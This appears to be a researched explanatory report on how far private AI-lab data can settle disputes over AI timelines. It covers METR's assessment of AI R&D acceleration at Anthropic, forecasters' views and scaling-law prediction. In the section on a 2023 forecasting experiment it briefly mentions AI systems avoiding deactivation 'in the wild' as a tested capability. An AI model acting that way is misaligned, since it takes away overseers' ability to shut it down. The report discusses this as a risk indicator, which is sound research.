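# Which AI timeline questions private lab data can and cannot resolve

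## What timeline forecasts depend on and what AI labs can see

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or doing most paid work. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates, and their distributions differ by years and sometimes by decades. Some of the evidence that might narrow these differences is known only inside the few companies ("labs") that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This private lab data includes the test results of unreleased models. How much it could settle depends on the milestone and on why the forecasters disagree.

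The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes unusually explicit timelines. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
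|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart but the 90% dates are forty years apart, so a single headline year would hide most of the disagreement. All three forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a treaty or a pause would not prove them wrong.

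### Why the milestone matters

An automated coder takes over the coding in AI research and development (AI R&D), the work that produces better models. An automated AI researcher would also choose which ideas to test and judge what the results mean, with little help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter standard, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has reached it when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

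Any of these could happen inside one company, perhaps before the public hears of it, but a large effect on the economy could not. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Even this definition describes what AI can do, not how widely it is used. Before output or employment changes much, firms have to buy the systems, reorganise work around them and satisfy regulators. According to the essay, inertia and regulation might slow AI's adoption in the wider economy without slowing its development. A forecast of an automated researcher in 2027 is therefore compatible with a forecast of a transformed economy in 2040, and people who cite these dates against each other may not disagree.

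### What it takes to resolve a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's timeline. Evidence resolves a crux if it is much more likely under one answer than under a rival answer, and if the two answers imply very different forecast dates.

Evidence from inside Anthropic met both conditions for some forecasters in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive distribution from their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher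 before 2029. Afterwards, all the post's forecasters expected it in 2027, and they named METR's assessment as the largest single reason.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the same assessment changed his views only slightly, because he had already assumed most of what METR found.

Other internal data could be striking and still reveal little about timelines. In the slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, AI doubles the speed of the labs' own researchers, yet the world order is largely unchanged by 2035. AI in that scenario handles clearly bounded tasks well, but the rest of a researcher's job limits the total gain. A leaked survey showing that researchers work twice as fast would therefore fit both the slow scenario and the early part of a fast one. Data can also be ambiguous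 to people who have access to it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

### How labs and evaluators measure a model

Labs build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in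 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, models learn skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant at this stage. Pretraining loss does not measure what they learn here. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's figures.

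That index (AECI) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score with an error range. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scores 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch also notes there that progress accelerated in 2024, at roughly the same time as labs were increasing their use of RL. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that one of four metrics showed no acceleration. That metric came from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch's tentative explanation is that recent RL had not focused on such conditions, but only a lab knows in detail what its RL focuses on.

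A time horizon expresses a model's test results as human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cited an 80% horizon of one hour and ten minutes for the most advanced model. METR had earlier estimated that horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the group's 2026 revision, puts the newer pace at tenfold growth a year. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities had become harder to measure.

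Forecasting a date from a model's horizon requires a further assumption about what horizon an Automated Coder would need. As Lifland and colleagues pointed out in August, it is unclear what that horizon is, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. A lab would face this uncertainty even if it knew its newest model's horizon to the minute.

### What the labs hold, and who else holds it

Most private lab data falls into eight kinds, and for several of them the lab is not the only holder.

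| Kind of data | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Capabilities before the public sees them | The lab, and sometimes evaluators under agreement |
| Small training runs | How results improve with computation, which lets staff predict a large run before paying for it | The lab's research staff |
| Loss curves | The trend in pretraining across models | The lab, unless it publishes them |
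| Agent logs | Which tasks staff hand to AI agents, and how often people step in | The lab |
| Compute allocation | The split of computing power between training, experiments, internal use and customers | The lab; cloud providers know the capacity they rent out |
| Customer usage | What customers use the models for, and how much | The lab for the traffic, the customer for the effect on its own work |
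| Contracts | Commitments to buy chips and power or to supply large clients | The lab and the other party |
| Release plans | When a model will go on sale, and on what conditions | The lab's leadership |

Unreleased models have already changed how outsiders read the trend. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 included one unreleased OpenAI model and three unreleased Anthropic models, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The internal models' scores ruled out the reading that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could have argued for that reading.

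Logs need more interpretation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the most useful knowledge isn't in any log. Anthropic interviewed the people who did the work behind the Mythos jump and attributed the jump to human research rather than to help from AI. In a passage that *Over eight months of progress in two* reproduces, the company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, since the details would be valuable to competitors.

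Outside evaluators now have some of this material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team assessing Anthropic spent 11 weeks on internal model scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. The team interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

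Other items are already partly public. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI R&D automation and suggest that third parties start with two, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power, because public sources allow rough estimates of them. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the share of the company's AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes.

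The table leaves out how customers change their organisations to use AI. A lab can see that a bank sends it ten times as many requests as last year, but not whether the bank has reorganised a department around the answers.

### An invented example with two waits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone comes after two independent waits. First, a lab must build a good enough system, and the forecaster's uncertainty about how long that will take has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 years. Then the rest of the world must put the system to use, which has a standard deviation of 5 years. The squares of the standard deviations add when the waits are independent, so the standard deviation of the total wait is √(2² + 5²) = √29, or about 5.4 years.

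Now the lab shares its private data, which halves the forecaster's uncertainty about the wait inside the lab from 2 years to 1. The total uncertainty becomes √(1² + 5²) = √26, or about 5.1 years. Even complete certainty about the wait inside the lab would leave 5 years of uncertainty. If the milestone is the lab's system itself, the wait outside the lab no longer counts, and the same disclosure cuts the total uncertainty from 2 years to 1.

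This result depends on the two waits being independent. An obstacle that delays the lab, such as models that cannot learn on the job, might also delay adoption. If the waits have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.5, the total spread is √39, or about 6.2 years, and knowing the lab's wait exactly reduces it to about 4.3 years. Lab data is therefore more useful for forecasting a distant milestone if the same obstacles affect both waits.

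Data can also shift a whole distribution without narrowing it much. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the project's uncertainty, the project answered that it should on average but could easily increase it. If timelines came to look longer, the probability would spread over more years in the far tail.

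### An experiment with cruxes

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" on AI risk, which they published in 2024. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

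Participants gave their forecast conditional on each possible answer to each candidate question, and the institute has released these numbers in its *adversarial-collab* code package. In the study's illustration of the scoring, a concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 25%. For at least half of each group, the best question was worth at least 5 to 10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The question in the illustration falls in that range.

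Such questions did little to bring the two sides together. The most effective one was whether the evaluator ARC Evals (now METR) would find that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as avoiding deactivation "in the wild". The researchers calculated that its answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. The discussion also had little effect. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they had heard.

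Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with many steps. No result due by 2030 bears directly on either starting point. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later tried another way of finding informative questions. They asked experts to draw up simplified networks of linked questions.

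The experiment was about catastrophe by 2100, not the date of a milestone, so it applies to timelines only by analogy. The analogy is closest for forecasts that cover decades and depend on developments across society. It is less close for the AI Futures forecasters who moved their forecasts to 2027 within a week of METR's assessment, because they were forecasting a milestone inside a lab and already shared a model for converting a measured speed-up into a date.

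## Three views of what inside knowledge is worth

Forecasters who disagree about dates often also disagree about how much private lab data is worth. Some consider it the best available evidence about the next few years. Others think lab staff know little that a well-connected outsider won't learn within months. Still others expect the decisive events to happen outside the labs, in the companies and institutions that have to put AI to use.

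### Lab data as the deciding evidence

The case for lab data is that timelines now depend mostly on whether AI is speeding up AI R&D, and that only the labs can observe whether it is.

Many people outside the labs accept the claim about timelines. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. AI systems would then build better successors at an increasing pace. A forecast that wrongly ruled out such an explosion could be decades too late.

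Anthropic makes the claim about observation in *When AI builds itself*, where it argues that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what models can do, but not how much those models speed up AI development. A model can score well on a coding test and still save its users little time if they have to check everything it writes.

One Anthropic experiment shows what a lab can do with its own records. Staff searched logs from January to March 2026 and collected 129 moments when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful direction. They gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

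These percentages overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge was also a Claude model. Still, the rise from 51% to 64% is evidence about the trend, and an outsider could not have measured it, because published papers rarely record researchers' wrong turns.

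Anthropic argues that Claude's abilities matter for timelines even though people still choose which problems to work on, because AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Major new ideas, such as the transformer (the network design behind current language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, data on how fast its staff complete ordinary experiments is relevant to the pace of AI progress even if Claude never learns to pick good problems.

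METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 strengthened this view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She compared it with a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating AI R&D, not from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic had just stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence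 (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year.

An outsider would struggle to check either part of the threshold, because the fastest progress is in unreleased models and the explanation for it is in internal records. Cotra had the same problem even though she works at METR, because she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the continuing speed-up. Her conclusion therefore depends partly on her colleagues' judgment of evidence she has not seen.

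Mowshowitz also thinks the inside information matters, but he does not think outsiders had to wait for it. People with access had been saying loudly that what they knew implied short timelines, and he had believed them. Others had not. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document published with a model) had already given an estimate of at least 1.5, so the public had the conclusion before it had the evidence.

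Taking insiders at their word is risky because they tend to believe in the technology they work on and often own shares in the companies building it. Mowshowitz also wants better access. He wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Access would not guarantee an answer, since even METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous. Outsiders can also test parts of the process without private data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and a lab's unreleased models might do better.

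### The crystal ball and the 2.5 months

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In *How useful is the information you get*, he compares having a crystal ball that reveals everything he would otherwise know n months from now with taking a job at a leading AI company and seeing what its employees see. He asks how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful to him in helping AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months.

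Shlegeris says he is not very sure of this number. He has asked some lab employees, whose median answer was similar, and he would like someone to run a proper survey. The number also depends on how much he already knows. He talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours, some of which seem to be leaks of important secrets. A lab job would presumably be worth more than 2.5 months to someone who relies on papers and news reports.

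He bases the estimate partly on past cases in which insiders knew something important first.

| What insiders knew | Their lead over the public |
|---|---|
| How capable GPT-4 was | About 7 months, from the end of pretraining to release |
| That OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, was much better than earlier models in some areas | About 10 months |
| The Chinchilla scaling result | No figure given; staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it |
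| That more RL on multi-step agent tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability | No figure given; OpenAI staff had "a big lead" |
| How Anthropic's Mythos performed on tests | One month from internal use to published results |

DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, so a better balance would produce a stronger model with the same amount of training computation. Shlegeris thinks that knowing this would have been useful for predicting AI progress. The finding about RL would have been useful too, but as a reason to expect slower progress. He mentions a forecast scenario by Josh Clymer that depends partly on large gains from more RL, and anyone who knew about the limits early would have had a reason to lengthen the timeline in such a forecast.

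The 2.5-month figure is lower than the table's leads of 7 and 10 months because Shlegeris thinks such long leads are rare and have become less likely. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it had little competition, and he doubts it could do the same with a leading model now. Labs usually release models soon after they finish training and testing them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a lab can keep to itself. They are not far behind the best closed models, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. Outsiders can study them to learn about methods such as RL. Shlegeris cautions, however, that developers probably trained many of these models on the outputs of stronger ones, so their methods may be further behind than their test scores are.

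Employees do not know everything either. Someone at Anthropic must wait for news of OpenAI's unreleased models much as an outsider does, although some companies are good at tracking rumours about competitors. OpenAI reportedly assumed, wrongly, that its rivals already knew how to combine RL with step-by-step reasoning. Companies also restrict information internally, and Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's access closes somewhat more than half the gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Insiders can also misjudge what they have. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even its builders, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

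The o1 case shows how badly insiders' public statements can mislead an outsider. In August 2024, Kannegieter considered in *AI Timelines and National Security* whether labs might have secret breakthroughs that would justify forecasts of AGI by 2027. He pointed out that this would contradict Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had recently said that the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. OpenAI released o1 the following month, and according to Shlegeris, the project had existed since at least November 2023.

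The 2.5-month figure measures information that helps with safety work, not with forecasting timelines. Shlegeris thinks the most important things employees know are how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong when they do, and how far particular colleagues can be trusted. Little of this would help predict when AI will automate research. He ranks advance knowledge of model capabilities second, and knowledge of new algorithms and architectures last. A forecaster would probably reverse that order. The right figure for timelines alone could therefore be higher or lower than 2.5 months, and Shlegeris does not estimate it.

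The number also measures how early employees learn something, regardless of how important it is. Most of what a lab employee hears in a given month would not change anyone's timeline. But METR's findings changed several forecasts considerably, and would have even if published ten weeks later. So it is possible to agree with Shlegeris that the typical lead is short and with Cotra that a few pieces of inside data are very important.

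As Shlegeris notes, the amount of progress in a month can also change. If capabilities improve twice as fast as before, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind misses as much progress as one who was 5 months behind used to. If labs also went back to holding models for 7 months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the outsider would miss the equivalent of 14 months of progress at the old speed.

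Shlegeris expects something like this to happen eventually. In the short run, competition should keep the gap small or shrink it further. But if one company gets well ahead because its AI is speeding up its research, it would be under less pressure to release its best models, and could use them internally while selling weaker ones. It might also sell finished products that reveal less about the underlying model, and its staff might stop gossiping. Regulation could push the other way. A California law, SB-53, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. On balance, though, Shlegeris expects the leading company to become more opaque, at a time when its information will probably matter more.

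He wrote this before Anthropic released Mythos, and so before METR's assessment. If METR is right about Anthropic, one condition for a wider gap, AI that speeds up a company's research, may already be met. The other condition, a company far enough ahead to delay its releases, is harder to establish. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 estimate and gave METR access, so it has not stopped sharing information altogether.

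### Deciding facts outside the labs

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" even though they transformed society. It contrasts this view with forecasts, hopeful or fearful, that treat AI as something like a separate species.

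Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and getting people to adopt the applications. Each has its own timescale. They argue that in safety-critical and other consequential areas, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because there are limits on how fast institutions, organisations and regulators can change. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the large language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of an application. Their example of early adoption is individuals using AI to create simple apps, and they suggest that a later stage of adaptation might bring extreme personalisation.

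A lab sees new methods before anyone else does, and often the first applications, but the later stages happen among its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard benchmarks as a poor guide to economic impact, because they measure progress in methods and not whether anyone finds a product useful. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who obtained an unreleased model's benchmark scores would learn about progress in methods a little sooner, but would learn nothing about whether hospitals or courts find AI useful.

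For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, did not welcome the people who moved towards their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. They asked how good someone's evidence was to begin with if one product could change their mind about the trajectory of AI. An unexpectedly strong internal model should presumably not change Narayanan and Kapoor's view either.

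They do not dismiss lab data altogether. In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan cites OpenAI's own usage figures, shared by its chief executive, Sam Altman, as evidence that adoption is slow. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day.

Narayanan's most direct response to the case for inside data concerns a chart Anthropic published showing how much of its AI R&D had reached each of several levels of automation. He praised the company's transparency but rejected the talk of an intelligence explosion that followed. He wrote that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating every task is different from automating the whole process. Automating the process would not necessarily speed up progress, and faster progress would not necessarily lead to recursive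 self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, so each of these inferences needs its own evidence.

He gave two reasons for doubting that they hold. The first was the experience of software companies, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. Their output has risen only moderately, and it is unclear whether users are better off. The second was what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. A lab can end up optimising the wrong thing because productivity is easy to see at the time, while real progress is clear only in retrospect. If he is right, even a lab cannot directly observe real progress, which is the quantity that matters most to a forecaster.

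METR's later assessment partly answers this argument, because METR estimated how fast the models themselves were improving, which is much closer to progress than a count of automated tasks. Narayanan could reply that the capability index behind the public estimate is still only a collection of tests. He also expects that even if AI performs every task anyone can specify, people will still do what he calls the interstitial work, which is essential but hard to formalise, and that this work would limit the overall speed.

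Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement has become more cautious. According to O'Reilly's article, he said shortly after GPT-5 came out that the arrival of recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns of adoption. By July 2026, he was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He still maintained that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

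In November he and two colleagues founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to study the question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than capabilities will. They plan to test regularly whether publicly available AI agents can do open-ended AI research, in an attempt to measure from outside the labs what Cotra and Anthropic think requires inside data. They report that expert reviewers rejected the papers from the first round.

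Ege Erdil also has long timelines, but for a different reason. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

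Erdil attributes most of this difference to the idea of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a lab's computing power and its supply of data not generated by AI stay fixed, but better AI finds more efficient ways to use them, which produces still better AI. If the cycle continues for long enough, a lab might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the existing evidence does not justify much confidence in this, and he puts the chance at "10-20%" over the next three years.

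Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than it sounds. Both agreed that the probabilities are not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case. Erdil's view has also shifted since 2025, when he told Patel that it would take about 30 years for AI to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely. He has expected slow progress partly because of Moravec's paradox, which holds that skills people find easy, such as common sense and physical dexterity, are often the hardest for machines. Even so, he now expects AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by next year. An Epoch AI podcast from his time there covered both the paradox and another of his themes, whether AI will transform the economy mainly through superhuman researchers or by automating a wide range of everyday tasks. Someone who expects the everyday tasks to matter more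 will learn less from a lab's research logs.

Erdil works at Google DeepMind, so his forecast shows that not everyone with inside information has short timelines. But he would not have seen the data that METR saw at another lab through his work there.

Erdil also has more reason than Narayanan to care about lab data, because his forecast depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion happens, and much of the evidence about that would come from inside a lab. His median of 2040 means a 50% chance of full automation by then. If an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation well before 2040, his 20% chance of an explosion accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. If lab data somehow proved that the explosion was coming, his median would move more than a decade earlier. If it proved the opposite, his chance of full automation by 2040 would fall to 37.5% (30 points out of the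 remaining 80), and his median would be somewhat later.

### Where the views conflict and where the milestones differ

Four disagreements remain after allowing for differences in emphasis.

- Does AI's help with AI research feed on itself when computing power is fixed? Kokotajlo thinks this more likely than not, and Erdil does not. Lab data is relevant here, because a lab can see how much each improvement in its models adds to the next.
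- Does automating more research tasks produce faster progress? Anthropic and Narayanan looked at the same company's figures and came to different conclusions, so more figures of the same kind may not bring them together.
- How long will labs keep important results to themselves? Shlegeris's 2.5 months depend on competition continuing to force early releases.
- Would very capable AI overcome the institutional obstacles to its use, or have to wait for them? Kapoor and colleagues accuse many AI executives of assuming that superintelligence would sweep the obstacles away. No lab has records that could settle this, since no such system has yet met the obstacles.

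Other disagreements are largely about which milestone people have in mind.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in the debate hosted by Patel | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil, in the same debate as Kokotajlo | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
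| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption in safety-critical and other consequential areas | Decades behind technical capability |

Kokotajlo's date is for research inside AI companies, while Erdil's appears to be for work in general. They do disagree about an intelligence explosion before 2029, where both were forecasting the same event.

Even the automation of AI research and an intelligence explosion are separate milestones. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI R&D will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A person could agree with Kokotajlo about automation and with Erdil about an intelligence explosion.

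Anthropic and the normal-technology group also agree more than their reputations suggest. Anthropic accepts that recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how factories, markets or societies work. For example, it says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Kapoor and colleagues similarly point out that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs, though they add that people could redesign the trials. Both accounts imply that delays outside the lab matter for when most patients benefit, and Anthropic's research logs contain little about those delays.

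Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel was describing. Patel replied that current models lack basic abilities to learn, so people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work are wrong. His own forecast is about what AI will be able to do after several more years of research.

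## How capable the next models will be

Private lab data helps more with this question than with any other that divides forecasters. A lab usually has finished models that it hasn't released, and its staff can test them. They can also predict some of a larger model's performance before the lab trains it.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as a lab puts more computation into training. Researchers describe the pattern with a curve called a scaling law, often of the form

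L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). E is a floor on the loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The lab trains a series of small models, measures their losses, and finds the values of E, A and α that best fit them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trains three models with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations and measures losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so the second tenfold increase in computation produced 80% as much improvement as the first. If that pattern continues, the next two drops will be about 0.13 and 0.10, and a run of 10²⁵ operations should end with a loss of about 1.91. The three small runs together use about 1% as much computation as the large one.

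Suppose a researcher finds a better training method, and small runs that use it match the old losses with a third of the computation. The method has a compute multiplier of 3. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then have an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵, and its predicted loss would be about 1.87 instead of 1.91. Or the lab could reach 1.91 with a third of the operations. Either way, the lab is assuming that a gain it found in small runs will hold in a large one, which isn't guaranteed.

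Labs take predicting the results of scaling seriously because large training runs are so expensive. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) describe predictable scaling as a way for engineers to work out what extra computation will achieve before they commit to it. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team for this work. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, said in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that controlled experiments are hard to run because too many things vary at once, and that researchers need to know what they cannot conclude from an experiment.

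Loss is also easier to predict than test scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict how two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), would score on eight standard tests. The predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores on four tests but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores varied a lot even between neighbouring snapshots of the same training run.

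### The curves OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until November 2026, the leading labs rarely disclosed their loss curves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published his company's curve while acknowledging that it gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood. He argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, progress in prediction is the main thing to track. He also wanted labs to use loss in shared safety standards. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response two weeks later.

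OpenAI's curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss of all of them on a fixed sample from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

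A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 40%. For the unreleased model, the figure is about 48%.

Most of that improvement is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 on this measure, although it came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra and her co-authors fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

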